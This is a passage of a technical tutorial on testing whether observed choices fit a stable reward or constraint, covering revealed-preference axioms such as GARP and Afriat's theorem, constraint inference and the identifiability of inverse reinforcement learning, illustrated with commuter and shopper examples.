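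A splice is valid only if the rewards add up along the route, or at least combine so that a better segment always makes a better whole. The two drives must also be in the same state where they meet. If speed affects which steps are possible next, the commuter must have passed the square at the same speed both times. Recorded drives almost never match exactly, so researchers group similar positions and speeds into cells. If the cells are too large, a bridge and the road beneath it can be treated as the same place.

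The vehicles have to be alike as well. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* cites a proof by Qadri and colleagues that an ideal method, given demonstrations of several tasks, learns to avoid every state from which failure is inevitable, not only the failures themselves. A gap of 20 metres at motorway speed may be such a state for a loaded truck but not for a small car. Splicing a truck's drive with a car's could therefore contradict a hypothesis that is true of both drivers.

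### Constraints that depend on history

Suppose the commuter went through a toll tunnel on her way from home to the square, the fast road from the square to the office has another toll tunnel, and she allows herself one toll per trip. Both of her drives obey this rule, but the 6-step splice breaks it by going through two tunnels. Her slow drive from home may therefore have been the best one available. The rule applies to the whole trip and forbids no single step, so a step she once took may not be open to her after a different beginning.

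We can restore the splicing test by adding the relevant part of the history to the state. "At the square, toll already paid" and "at the square, no toll yet" then become different states, so the two drives no longer share a state there. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) uses this approach to learn rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "wait until the light is green". It translates each rule into a small automaton that tracks how much of the rule the robot has fulfilled. It then adds the automaton's state to the robot's, so that the rule applies step by step again.

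The researcher must specify this memory before the test. If the state records everything that has happened so far, two drives share a state only until they first differ, so splicing them produces no new routes. The test is then no stronger than a comparison of whole drives. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes constraint models with this much freedom, in which a neural network computes the cost from the whole trajectory without breaking it into steps.

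### Limits on an average

Under a soft constraint, one trip through the tunnel shows little, so the test must compare whole policies. Lindner and colleagues describe each policy by its average features, such as how often it uses the tunnel and how fast it drives, with later steps counting for less. They assume each hidden cost is a weighted sum of these features.

If two policies respect such a limit, so does any mixture of them. The commuter could toss a coin each morning to choose between the two policies, and her average cost would lie between theirs. The mixtures that Lindner and colleagues allow form the convex hull of the demonstrations, which is the set of all weighted averages of their features. The demonstrator certainly had the policies in this hull available, so a demonstrator who maximizes the known reward must do at least as well as every one of them.

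If the reward is itself a weighted sum of the same features, the best point in the hull is one of the demonstrations, so the test is the weak axiom applied to averages. If the driver's styles (2, 3) and (3, 2) are averages over many trips, her verdicts stay the same. Any set of demonstrations that passes also fits a model that limits averages, because Lindner and colleagues prove that a finite list of linear costs and thresholds can describe the hull.

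The test is stronger if the reward depends on something the features leave out. Suppose the limits concern only speed and distance to other cars, and the goal is to arrive early. A driver who takes a needless detour may have the same averages for both as one who drives straight to the office. The direct drive lies in the hull, so the constraint must allow it, and the driver who took the detour fails the test.

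Kim and colleagues object that a program confined to the hull can only replay earlier behaviour and may do very badly on a new task. That is a drawback for a robot, but staying within the hull is useful in a test because a failure then does not depend on guesses about what else the constraint might allow.

The averages are harder to obtain. Lindner and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs that guarantees safety when averages are estimated from samples. With two features, one limit, two demonstrated policies and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the formula gives about 3,700 runs of each policy to keep the excess cost below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 10, with 95 percent confidence. This is a worst-case figure, so real data may need fewer runs. Still, a few dozen human drives may not show whether two averages truly conflict.

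### One linear cost and one threshold

The hull may have many sides, each corresponding to a separate limit. Many models of demonstrations are stricter and allow only one cost $c$ and one threshold $\varepsilon$. For a single task, this restriction rules out no additional demonstrations, because the cost can be the reward itself and the threshold can be whatever the demonstrator earned. The constraint is then "do not earn more than this", which is implausible but fits the demonstrations.

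With several tasks the stricter model can fail where the weak axiom passes, although we then need to know what is physically possible. Take the driver who passed, with (3, 2) on trip A and (2, 3) on trip B, and suppose that the car can reach any value of each feature from 0 to 3. The single limit

$$\text{time saved} + \text{comfort} \le 5$$

explains both choices. On trip A she raises time saved to its maximum of 3 and has 2 left for comfort, and on trip B she does the reverse.

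Now suppose that the car can reach values up to 4. Under the same limit, she should have chosen (4, 1) on trip A, which earns 13 instead of 11. Changing the limit's weights doesn't help. Both of her choices are now inside the car's range, so she could have moved a little in either direction along the line where the limit binds. If no such move raises the reward on trip A, the limit must weight the features 3 to 1, as the reward does. On trip B it must weight them 1 to 3. No single linear limit does both, so the hypothesis fails. Three limits together would explain her choices, namely a cap of 3 on each feature and a cap of 5 on their sum.

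The same argument limits where an identification result by Kim and colleagues applies. Their condition for recovering one linear cost, which they call strong, requires every demonstrated policy to lie in the interior of the achievable set. An optimal policy can lie there only if the task's reward ranks the achievable policies just as the cost does, so the tasks can differ in little besides the scale of their rewards.

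Kim and colleagues work with constraints that hold across tasks. For example, a kitchen robot must not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. They use several tasks because learning from only one, as the likelihood method does, tends to produce a constraint that rules out everything the demonstrator did not do. The proof that the weak axiom is sufficient uses a constraint much like this. It works there because the proof only has to show that some constraint fits, but a robot that obeyed it could do nothing new.

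Kim and colleagues' procedure could also serve as a test. For one task, it looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that cost no more than the demonstrator's policy under every candidate cost function. If that policy earns strictly more than the demonstrator's, no candidate constraint explains the demonstrator's choice, because any constraint the demonstrator obeyed would have allowed the higher-reward policy too. Kim and colleagues count this result as a success, since they want a program that performs at least as well as the demonstrator and is about as safe, even if the demonstrator was not optimal. But someone testing whether the demonstrator was optimal under a constraint of the stated kind would reject that hypothesis.

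Whether such a surplus can appear depends on the candidate cost functions. If they come from a neural network that can represent any cost, one of them will penalize whatever the better policy does differently, so demonstrations of a single task can never fail the test. Demonstrations of two tasks can still fail, because the same cost function has to explain both.

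## Test for a stable preference when the limits are known

Sometimes we know a person's limits but not their goal. Prices and money limit a shopper, and roadworks limit the commuter. Economists have studied the shopper's case since 1938, when Paul Samuelson asked what purchases alone reveal about preferences. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, follows the work from Samuelson through Houthakker (1950) and Afriat (1967) to Varian (1982), who named the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

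### What a purchase reveals

Suppose that at prices $p_t$ a shopper buys the bundle $x_t$, a list of quantities. If another bundle $x_s$ would have cost no more, she could have had it instead, and economists call $x_t$ directly revealed preferred to $x_s$. If $x_s$ would have cost less, the preference is strict, because she could have had $x_s$ and something extra. In symbols,

$$x_t \,R\, x_s \;\text{ if }\; p_t\cdot x_s \le p_t\cdot x_t, \qquad x_t \,P\, x_s \;\text{ if }\; p_t\cdot x_s < p_t\cdot x_t .$$

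These comparisons form chains. If $x_1 R\, x_2$ and $x_2 R\, x_3$, a shopper with a stable preference likes $x_1$ at least as much as $x_3$, even if she could not afford $x_3$ when she bought $x_1$. A chain that returns to its starting point is a cycle, and the axioms differ in which cycles they forbid.

| Axiom | Forbidden cycles |
|---|---|
| Weak | Two purchases, with at least one strict step |
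| Generalized (GARP) | Any length, with at least one strict step |
| Strong | Any length, if the bundles are not all the same, even when every step is a tie |
| Quasi | Any length, if every step is strict |

The quasi axiom comes from De Pascale and Pegon (2026), in *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem*. Their version of Samuelson's weak axiom is stricter than the one in the table because it forbids any two-purchase cycle between different bundles, even a tie. The strong axiom suits a person with a single best bundle for every budget, while GARP allows several equally good ones.

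The treatment of ties can decide the result. Suppose apples cost 1 and loaves 2, and the shopper spends 6 on six apples when two loaves would have cost 4. Later a loaf costs 3, and she spends 6 on two loaves when six apples would also have cost 6. Her purchases violate GARP because she strictly preferred the apples the first time, but they satisfy the quasi axiom because the second comparison is a tie. If a loaf had cost 2.99 the second time, she would have spent 5.98, which is too little to buy six apples, and her purchases would have satisfied every axiom in the table.

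### The procedure

To test a record of $T$ purchases for GARP:

1. Make a table in which row $t$ and column $s$ hold $p_t\cdot x_s$, the cost of bundle $s$ at the prices of purchase $t$. The diagonal then shows what she actually spent.
2. In each row, mark every cost that is no higher than the diagonal one, and note which are strictly lower.
3. Close the chains with Warshall's algorithm. Take each purchase $k$ in turn, and wherever there is a mark from $t$ to $k$ and another from $k$ to $s$, add a mark from $t$ to $s$.
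4. Look for a strict step back, which is a mark from $t$ to $s$ when $x_s$ is directly and strictly preferred to $x_t$. GARP fails if there is one.

For example, at prices (1, 2) a person buys 2 apples and 4 loaves, and at prices (2, 1) the same person buys 4 apples and 2 loaves:

| | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| At prices (1, 2) | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| At prices (2, 1) | 8 | 10 (bought) |

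Each row contains a cost below the one on the diagonal, so (2, 4) and (4, 2) are each strictly preferred to the other. There are no further chains to add. GARP fails because it doesn't allow a bundle to be preferred to another that is strictly preferred to it. In effect, this person buys more of whichever good is more expensive.

Step 3 matters once there are three goods. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues (2020), in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, give an example with prices (4, 1, 5), (5, 4, 1) and (1, 5, 4), at which a shopper buys (4, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 4) respectively:

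| | Cost of bundle 1 | Cost of bundle 2 | Cost of bundle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices 1 | 22 (bought) | 13 | 25 |
| Prices 2 | 25 | 22 (bought) | 13 |
| Prices 3 | 13 | 25 | 22 (bought) |

No two purchases contradict each other, so the weak axiom holds. For example, the shopper could afford bundle 2 when she bought bundle 1, but she could not afford bundle 1 when she bought bundle 2. Warshall's algorithm then adds a mark from bundle 1 to bundle 3 by way of bundle 2. Since bundle 3 is strictly preferred to bundle 1, GARP fails.

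A person can produce such a cycle without ever reversing a choice between two options. Suppose the commuter ranks the routes motorway, bridge, village road for speed; bridge, village road, motorway for cost; and village road, motorway, bridge for comfort. If she always takes whichever of two routes ranks higher on two of the three counts, she prefers the motorway to the bridge, the bridge to the village road and the village road to the motorway. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues offer majority voting among several "selves" as one explanation for people who satisfy the weak axiom but not GARP. They report that GARP failures are routine both in the field and in the laboratory, but failures of the weak axiom are not.

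With only two goods, the weak axiom and GARP are equivalent, a result that Dziewulski and colleagues trace to Rose (1958). A shopper whose preferences form longer cycles can therefore look consistent in a two-good experiment, so detecting such cycles requires at least three goods.

### Afriat's theorem

A utility maximizer satisfies GARP, because going round a forbidden cycle would make the utility of some bundle greater than itself. Afriat proved that the converse is also true. For any finite record of purchases at positive prices, these statements are equivalent:

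- Some utility function explains every purchase, and near any bundle there is always a better one.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$ such that, for all $s$ and $t$,

$$u_s \;\le\; u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x_s - x_t) .$$

- Some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function explains every purchase. Concave means that a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the matching average of their utilities.

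$u_t$ is the utility of the bundle bought at $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is roughly what one more unit of money was worth to the shopper then. In the two-bundle example, the inequalities require $u_2 \le u_1 - 2\lambda_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 - 2\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -2(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, which is impossible for positive $\lambda$s.

Each budget contains infinitely many bundles that the shopper did not buy, yet the test compares only those she bought. These comparisons suffice because the numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t$ determine a utility for every other bundle:

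$$U(x) = \min_t \,\big\{\, u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x - x_t) \,\big\} .$$

Any bundle that cost no more than $x_t$ makes the $t$-th expression at most $u_t$, so its utility is at most $u_t$. The inequalities ensure that $x_t$ itself has utility exactly $u_t$, so $x_t$ is a best choice from its budget.

To see the construction at work, keep the first purchase, (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), but suppose the person has only 7 to spend at prices (2, 1) and buys (3, 1). GARP now holds, because (2, 4) would have cost 8 the second time. The numbers come from working down the ranking, as in the proof by Dziewulski and colleagues. Give the top bundle, (2, 4), $u_1 = 0$ and $\lambda_1 = 1$. At the first prices (3, 1) would have cost 5, which is 5 less than the person spent, so set $u_2 = -5$. At the second prices (2, 4) would have cost 1 more than the person spent, so $\lambda_2$ must be at least 5 to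 bring the utility back up to 0. With $\lambda_2 = 5$, the utility of $a$ apples and $b$ loaves is

$$U(a,b) = \min\{\,a + 2b - 10,\;\; 10a + 5b - 40\,\}.$$

This gives (2, 4) a utility of 0 and (3, 1) a utility of −5, and nothing else within either budget does better.

Any larger $\lambda_2$ would explain the purchases equally well, but it would change the predictions. With $\lambda_2 = 5$, the person prefers (4, 2) to 2 apples and 3.5 loaves. With $\lambda_2 = 7$, the preference is reversed. For this reason, Krishnamurthy (2025) recommends estimating a set of utilities instead of a single one in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*. He uses Afriat's theorem to decide whether an adversary's radar is optimizing anything, and then to estimate what. He also explains how to find the numbers directly. Multiplying all of them by the same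 positive constant doesn't change whether the inequalities hold, so one can require every $\lambda_t$ to be at least 1 and solve a standard linear program.

Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that once a person's purchases pass the test, no further test of the same purchases can reject utility maximization. But passing isn't evidence that the person's utility function is concave, because Afriat's theorem guarantees that some concave function fits the purchases whether or not the true one is concave.

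### When more is not better

A cheaper bundle counts as strictly worse only if more is better, which is plausible for groceries but often doubtful for other behaviour.

Suppose the two quantities are hours spent on two unpleasant chores, and the prices are the credits each hour earns. The person has to earn 10 credits a week. In the first week the chores pay 1 and 2 credits an hour, and the person does 2 hours of the first and 4 of the second. In the second week the rates are reversed, and so are the hours. The same numbers failed GARP, but they make sense here because the person does more of whichever chore pays better. The choices minimize $a^2 + b^2$, a measure of effort that grows faster than the hours.

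A following distance is harder still, because a driver may dislike both 10 metres and 100. Seror extended Afriat's theorem to people with an unknown ideal point in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024). The intended data are surveys that respondents answer repeatedly, each time under a different linear budget on their answers. He and Hu (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability*, describe the test in two steps:

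1. Propose an ideal point. If all the weights in the budget are positive, each set of answers must either fall short of the ideal on every question or exceed it on every question, apart from exact matches.
2. Where the answers exceed the ideal, reverse the signs of the weights, so that less becomes better. Then test the whole record for GARP.

The two weeks of chores pass the test with an ideal of zero hours. There are $2^n$ possible patterns of signs for $n$ rounds, but He and Hu prove that at most $2(m+1)n$ of them matter for $m$ questions. For 10 questions and 20 rounds, that reduces about a million patterns to 440. Step 1 is restrictive, though, because a respondent who ends up short on one question and over on another fails it, even if the answers maximize a stable goal.

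### Menus that are not straight budget lines

Many limits are curved, such as a limit on fuel when a driver's fuel use rises faster than speed. Let $g_t(x)$ be negative inside the limit on occasion $t$ and zero at its edge. Forges and Minelli (2009) proved that GARP still tests for a stable preference if $g_t$ replaces the comparison of costs, so that $x_t R\, x_s$ when $g_t(x_s) \le 0$ and the preference is strict when $g_t(x_s) < 0$. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's version of the result requires, among other things, that $g_t$ is continuous and never falls as quantities rise, and that the person's choice lies at the edge of the limit.

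With curved limits, however, GARP no longer guarantees a concave utility. Suppose a voucher is good for either up to 8 apples and 1 loaf or up to 5 of each, and a shopper takes 8 apples and 1 loaf. A second voucher is good for either up to 1 apple and 8 loaves or up to 5 of each, and she takes 1 apple and 8 loaves. Neither voucher covered her other choice, so GARP holds. But both covered 5 of each, so she strictly prefers both of her choices to their average, 4.5 of each. If her preference were convex, the average would be at least as good as the worse of the two. A preference based on a weighted sum of apples and loaves is convex, so no weights can explain her choices, even though her preference may be stable.

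*Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) turns this reasoning into a general test. In any group of chosen bundles, one is the worst, and a convex preference ranks every mixture of the group at least as high as that one. The data therefore contradict convexity if every bundle in the group is strictly preferred to some mixture, or to something revealed preferred to a mixture. The test starts with all the chosen bundles and discards those that could be the worst, until it finds a contradiction or runs out of bundles. It needs at most one check per purchase. If the data fail, that is a reason to fit a more flexible reward than a weighted sum of features.

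When options are indivisible, choices can also fail GARP even though they fit a stable preference. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a shopper with 3 to spend who buys one unit of a good that costs 3, when one unit of another costs 2. The prices are then reversed, and she again buys the more expensive good. Her choices fail GARP, but she may like the two goods equally, since the 1 left over from buying the cheaper good would buy nothing. Polisson and Quah (2013) showed that the failure is a genuine contradiction if she can spend the change on something divisible that she values.

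Routes are indivisible and often have no price, so strict preferences must be inferred another way. Richter's 1966 solution requires knowing every option the person finds acceptable on each menu. Any other option on that menu is strictly worse than the acceptable ones. For any kind of option, a stable preference explains the answers exactly when no cycle of preferences contains a strict one.

A second approach, from Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2017), needs only one choice from each menu and a ranking that the researcher is willing to assume. For the commuter, we might assume that a faster route is better if the toll is the same. On Monday, the motorway takes 30 minutes with a toll of 4, the bridge takes 40 minutes and is free, and she takes the motorway. On Tuesday, the bridge is still free but takes 45 minutes, the motorway is unchanged, and she takes the bridge. Monday's choice implies that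 she likes the motorway at least as much as Monday's bridge, which is better than Tuesday's slower bridge, so she strictly prefers the motorway to Tuesday's bridge. Tuesday's choice contradicts this, even if she can be indifferent between the route she takes and the one she passes over.

### Tests of expected utility

GARP allows almost any goal. When outcomes are uncertain, researchers often want to test a narrower hypothesis, that people maximize expected utility. A bundle now lists the money received in each state of the world, such as heads or tails, and its value is

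$$\sum_s \mu_s\, u(x_s),$$

where $\mu_s$ is the probability of state $s$ and $u$ is the utility of money.

A single purchase can refute this hypothesis, although it can never violate GARP. Dziewulski and colleagues consider a fair coin, where a ticket that pays 1 on heads costs 2 and a ticket that pays 1 on tails costs 1. Someone buys one heads ticket. The same money would have bought two tails tickets, which pay 2 at the same odds, so nobody who prefers more money and cares only about amounts and their probabilities would buy the heads ticket. The purchase is consistent with the utility function $3h + t$, where $h$ and $t$ are the payouts on heads and tails. Someone could have this utility function because they think heads is three times as likely as tails, or because they need money more when the coin lands heads.

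Other data rule out those explanations too. Suppose heads tickets always cost 1. When tails tickets cost 2, a person buys 6 on heads and 1 on tails, for a total of 8. When tails tickets cost 4, the person buys 5 on heads and 4 on tails, for a total of 21. GARP holds, since the second bundle would have cost 13 the first time. Under expected utility with a fair coin and a smooth $u$, the last unit of money must be equally useful on heads and on tails, so the two purchases imply

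$$\frac{u'(6)}{u'(1)} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{u'(5)}{u'(4)} = \frac{1}{4} .$$

If each extra unit of money is worth no more than the one before, then $u'(6) \le u'(5)$ and $u'(1) \ge u'(4)$, so the first ratio can't exceed the second, but it is twice as large. A biased coin would multiply both ratios by the same factor, so no belief about the coin resolves the contradiction.

The general tests check any number of purchases for such contradictions. They pair larger payments with smaller ones, multiply the corresponding price ratios, and reject expected utility if the product exceeds 1. When the probabilities are known, the test first divides the prices by them, and each purchase must appear equally often on the larger and the smaller side, which cancels the unknown value of money at each purchase. Echenique credits this version to Kubler, Selden and Wei (2014). When the probabilities are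 unknown, each state must also appear equally often on both sides, which cancels the probabilities. Echenique and Saito (2015) proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient.

A rejection by these tests doesn't rule out every utility function, or even every expected utility. In the coin example, Afriat's theorem guarantees that some increasing, concave function of the two payments fits both purchases, but that function isn't a weighted sum of separate concave utilities for heads and tails. Expected utility would also fit if $u$ jumped at 1, 4 and 6, as it might for someone with bills of those sizes to pay.

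Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020) developed a test of expected utility that allows such jumps. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) extends their approach to uncertainty and applies both GARP and the expected-utility test to the same subject's choices from many budgets. Large records of one person's choices almost always contain some violations of GARP, so the comparison uses the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) to measure how nearly the choices comply.

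In a constrained decision process, the person maximizes an expected sum of rewards, so it matters for constraint inference which hypothesis fails. A person who satisfies GARP but fails the expected-utility test, even with jumps allowed, may still have a stable goal. But no reward that depends only on the money received can represent that goal at the stated probabilities.

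## Test behaviour over time when the reward is unknown

A shopper gets her apples as soon as she pays for them, but a driver may move into the slow lane and lose time now because her exit is a kilometre ahead. Her lane change shows at most that she prefers the future it leads to, not that she likes the slow lane, and that future also depends on the traffic and on what she does next. To test such behaviour, we need a model of how each action changes the chances of every later state, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much later rewards count. Together they determine which futures she could have had, as prices and income determined what the shopper could have bought.

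### The inequalities for a policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose there are $d$ states, and the policy $\pi$ names one action in each. The symbols are:

- $R$, the unknown reward, a list of $d$ numbers, one for each state.
- $P_a$, a table whose row $s$ gives the probability of each next state if the person takes action $a$ in state $s$.
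- $P_\pi$, the same kind of table for a person who follows the policy in every state.
- $I$, the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The policy is optimal exactly when

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \qquad \text{for every action } a ,$$

where the inequality must hold in every row. The part $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ equals $R + \gamma P_\pi R + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 R + \dots$, which is the total discounted reward from each state onward. Call this list of values $V$. Then $P_\pi V$ is the average value of the next state if the person follows the policy, and $P_a V$ is the average if they take $a$ once and then return to the policy. The inequality therefore requires that no single departure from the policy pays. Checking single departures is enough, because if some other policy did better, one departure would already pay in some state. The reward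 of the current state drops out, since the person receives it whatever they do next.

If $R$ is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and every policy passes. Every policy also passes if the reward is constant, because all states then have the same value. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that this problem remains however many environments we observe. So the inequalities can't rule out any policy as long as we allow constant rewards.

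Many methods avoid the trivial answer, a constant reward, by selecting another reward from those that fit. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, choose the one closest to a prior guess. If that guess is zero everywhere, their procedure returns zero for any policy. A test has to exclude constant rewards from the start. As with Afriat's inequalities, the scale is arbitrary, so we can take one choice that we know was not a tie, require its inequality to hold by at least 1, and use a linear program to check whether any reward still fits.

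Consider a road with two lanes, on which a driver can stay in her lane or switch at every step. If she always moves to the right lane and then stays there, the values are $V_{\text{right}} = R_{\text{right}}/(1-\gamma)$ and $V_{\text{left}} = R_{\text{left}} + \gamma V_{\text{right}}$. Both inequalities reduce to

$$V_{\text{right}} - V_{\text{left}} = R_{\text{right}} - R_{\text{left}} \ge 0 ,$$

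and any reward that favours the right lane explains her. If she instead stays in whichever lane she happens to be in, each lane must be at least as good as the other. Only a constant reward fits, so she fails once we exclude constants.

She may simply dislike changing lanes, so it would be odd to call her irrational. A reward that depends only on the lane cannot express that dislike. But if the reward can also depend on the action, a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else again explains any behaviour, even though it is not constant. A single policy can fail the test only if we restrict the rewards further.

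### Kalman's condition for a feedback rule

Kalman studied one such restriction in control theory in 1964, before the term "inverse reinforcement learning" existed. He asked when a linear feedback rule, which corrects an error in proportion to its size, is optimal for some quadratic cost.

Suppose a person uses a joystick to keep a pointer at the centre of a screen. At distance $x$ from the centre, the pointer drifts outward at speed $x$, and the person pushes it inward at speed $u = kx$. Any $k$ above 1 brings it back. The person's cost is $qx^2 + u^2$, added up over time, where the unknown weight $q \ge 0$ says how much error matters relative to effort. If the pointer starts at distance 1, the total squared error is $1/(2(k-1))$ and the total effort is $k^2/(2(k-1))$:

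| $k$ | Total squared error | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

A person who pushes with $k = 1.5$ keeps the pointer centred, but $k = 2$ would have reduced both error and effort. No weight $q$ makes $k = 1.5$ optimal, because the best $k$ for a given $q$ is $1 + \sqrt{1+q}$, which is never below 2. A person who pushes with $k = 3$, however, is acting optimally for $q = 3$.

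By Kalman's general theorem, a stable rule is optimal if and only if the absolute value of its return difference is at least 1 at every frequency. To find the return difference, an engineer opens the feedback loop, sends in an oscillation and subtracts what comes back from what went in. For the pointer, the return difference at frequency $\omega$ is $1 + k/(i\omega - 1)$, and a stable rule meets the condition exactly when $k \ge 2$.

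Engineers have also inferred the weights in a human subject's cost function from the subject's feedback rule, and these weights agreed with the goals they had given the subject. When no weights produce the rule exactly, their method searches for an approximate solution. For our purposes, the lack of an exact solution is the result that matters, although it may also mean that the model of the task left out something, such as the subject's reaction time.

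The cost must penalize only error and effort. If it could be $(u - 1.5x)^2$, which penalizes departures from the person's own rule, then $k = 1.5$ would also be optimal.

### A second environment with the same reward

Amin and Singh keep the reward general but observe the person in several environments with different dynamics (how actions lead from state to state). They assume that the person is exactly optimal in each environment, that each state has the same reward in all of them, and that the researcher knows the dynamics and the discount factor. Each environment then gives a set of inequalities, and the reward must satisfy every set.

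On a dry day, the driver always moves to the right lane and stays there. On a wet day the traffic is dense, so an attempt to switch succeeds only half the time. On that day she stays in the left lane whenever she is in it, and tries to reach it whenever she is not. In the order left, right, the wet day's tables are

$$P_{\text{stay}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{\text{switch}} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_\pi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix},$$

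and both inequalities become

$$\frac{R_{\text{left}} - R_{\text{right}}}{2-\gamma} \;\ge\; 0 .$$

Her behaviour on the dry day implies $R_{\text{right}} \ge R_{\text{left}}$. Some non-constant reward fits her behaviour on either day alone, but only a constant reward fits both days. If she had a strict preference on either day, no single reward explains both.

She may have a good reason, such as spray from trucks in the right lane, but if we let the reward depend on the weather, her choices on the two days can no longer contradict each other.

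With only two lanes, the contradiction is a simple reversal. Delays matter more in Amin and Singh's mazes. In one example, an agent takes the shortest path to a square $x$, which does not show whether another square $y$ also has a reward. By moving the walls, the researchers find that the agent prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4. Suppose the agent later went to $x$ when $x$ was 12 steps away and $y$ was 3. Moving $x$ further away and $y$ nearer can only favour $y$, so if nothing else in the maze attracts the agent, no positive rewards for the two squares can explain both choices, whatever the discount factor.

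Researchers who can build any environment they like need very few to find the reward. Amin and Singh first find the best state with a knockout tournament, in which the agent chooses between staying in one state and moving to another. They find the worst state with a similar tournament. In every other state, they then offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjust the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. With 100 states and a precision of one hundredth of the reward range, this takes about 21 environments, seven for each tournament and seven for the gambles.

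The procedure accepts every answer as accurate, so it would return a reward even for someone who answers at random. We can turn it into a test by checking the tournaments against the gambles. If one state beat another in a tournament but got a clearly lower value in the gambles, no non-constant reward fits the answers.

Real experimenters can rarely do more than move a maze's walls. Amin and Singh simulated agents in mazes of 100 squares, where the best square was worth 10. Even the best single-maze method they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 on average.

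### Noisy choices

Recorded drivers don't do the same thing every time they are in the same state, so exact optimality will nearly always fail. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume softmax choice at each step instead. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$, where

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')\, v(s') .$$

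Here $v(s')$ is the value of the next state, $P_a(s,s')$ is the probability of reaching it, and $\lambda$ is a known measure of noise. Under this model, a constant reward no longer fits all behaviour, because it predicts that the person picks all actions equally often.

Still, one policy in one environment is not enough to test whether the behaviour fits some reward. For any policy $\pi(a|s)$ that gives every action a positive probability, the reward $r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s)$ reproduces it exactly. Cao and colleagues prove that many other rewards do too, one for each choice of the values $v$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ unknown values, but the policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities.

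They then consider two policies that come from the same reward but from different discount factors or different dynamics. They assume that the researcher knows both policies completely, along with both environments, and that the environments differ enough. Formally, if two functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ satisfy

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')\,w(s') \;=\; \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P_a(s,s')\,\tilde w(s') \qquad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a ,$$

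at least one of them must be constant. The tildes mark the second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that in this case either no reward fits both policies, or exactly one does, apart from an added constant. They want to identify the reward, so they are mainly interested in the second outcome. For testing the assumption, the first one matters.

On the two-lane road, we can work out when each outcome occurs. The advantage of switching over staying is

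$$\begin{aligned}
\text{from the left:}\quad & r(\text{left, switch}) - r(\text{left, stay}) + \gamma\,(v_{\text{right}} - v_{\text{left}}), \\
\text{from the right:}\quad & r(\text{right, switch}) - r(\text{right, stay}) + \gamma\,(v_{\text{left}} - v_{\text{right}}).
\end{aligned}$$

If we add the two lines, the values cancel, because whatever the driver gains by moving right she loses by moving back. Dividing each advantage by $\lambda$ gives the logarithm of the odds of switching. The product of the two odds therefore depends only on $r$ and $\lambda$, so it must be the same for every discount factor. It must also be the same in the rain, since dense traffic halves both terms with $v$.

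Suppose on dry days the driver switches with probability 0.8 in the left lane and 0.2 in the right. The odds are 4 and 1/4, and their product is 1. If the probabilities on wet days are 0.6 and 0.4, the product is again 1, and some reward fits both kinds of day. If they are 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 4, and no reward fits both, even one that depends on the action. Noisier choices in the rain would not explain this, because a product of 1 stays 1 for any $\lambda$.

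Observed frequencies never match such an equation exactly. With 100 independent choices per lane in each kind of weather, the gap between 1 and 4 is about 2.9 standard errors on the logarithmic scale, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

If we assume the reward depends only on the lane, one environment is enough for a test. The two differences in $r$ are then zero, so the product must equal 1. Cao and colleagues give the general version, a system with one equation for each pair of state and action but only one unknown for each state. The driver who usually stays in her lane, whichever lane that is, also fails this test.

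An experimenter can change the discount factor by changing the chance that the task ends after each step. A reward ten steps away is worth less if the task will probably be over by then.

### Imperfect demonstrators and empty sets

Softmax choice assumes a particular shape of error. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask instead for an upper bound on how much each demonstrator loses by not being optimal. They describe demonstrator $k$ by $d_k(s,a)$, the share of discounted time that the demonstrator spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. A policy then resembles a shopper's bundle, and the environment determines the set $\Phi$ of possible bundles. A reward $r$ is feasible if, for every demonstrator,

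$$\max_{d \in \Phi}\; r\cdot d \;-\; r\cdot d_k \;\le\; \varepsilon_k ,$$

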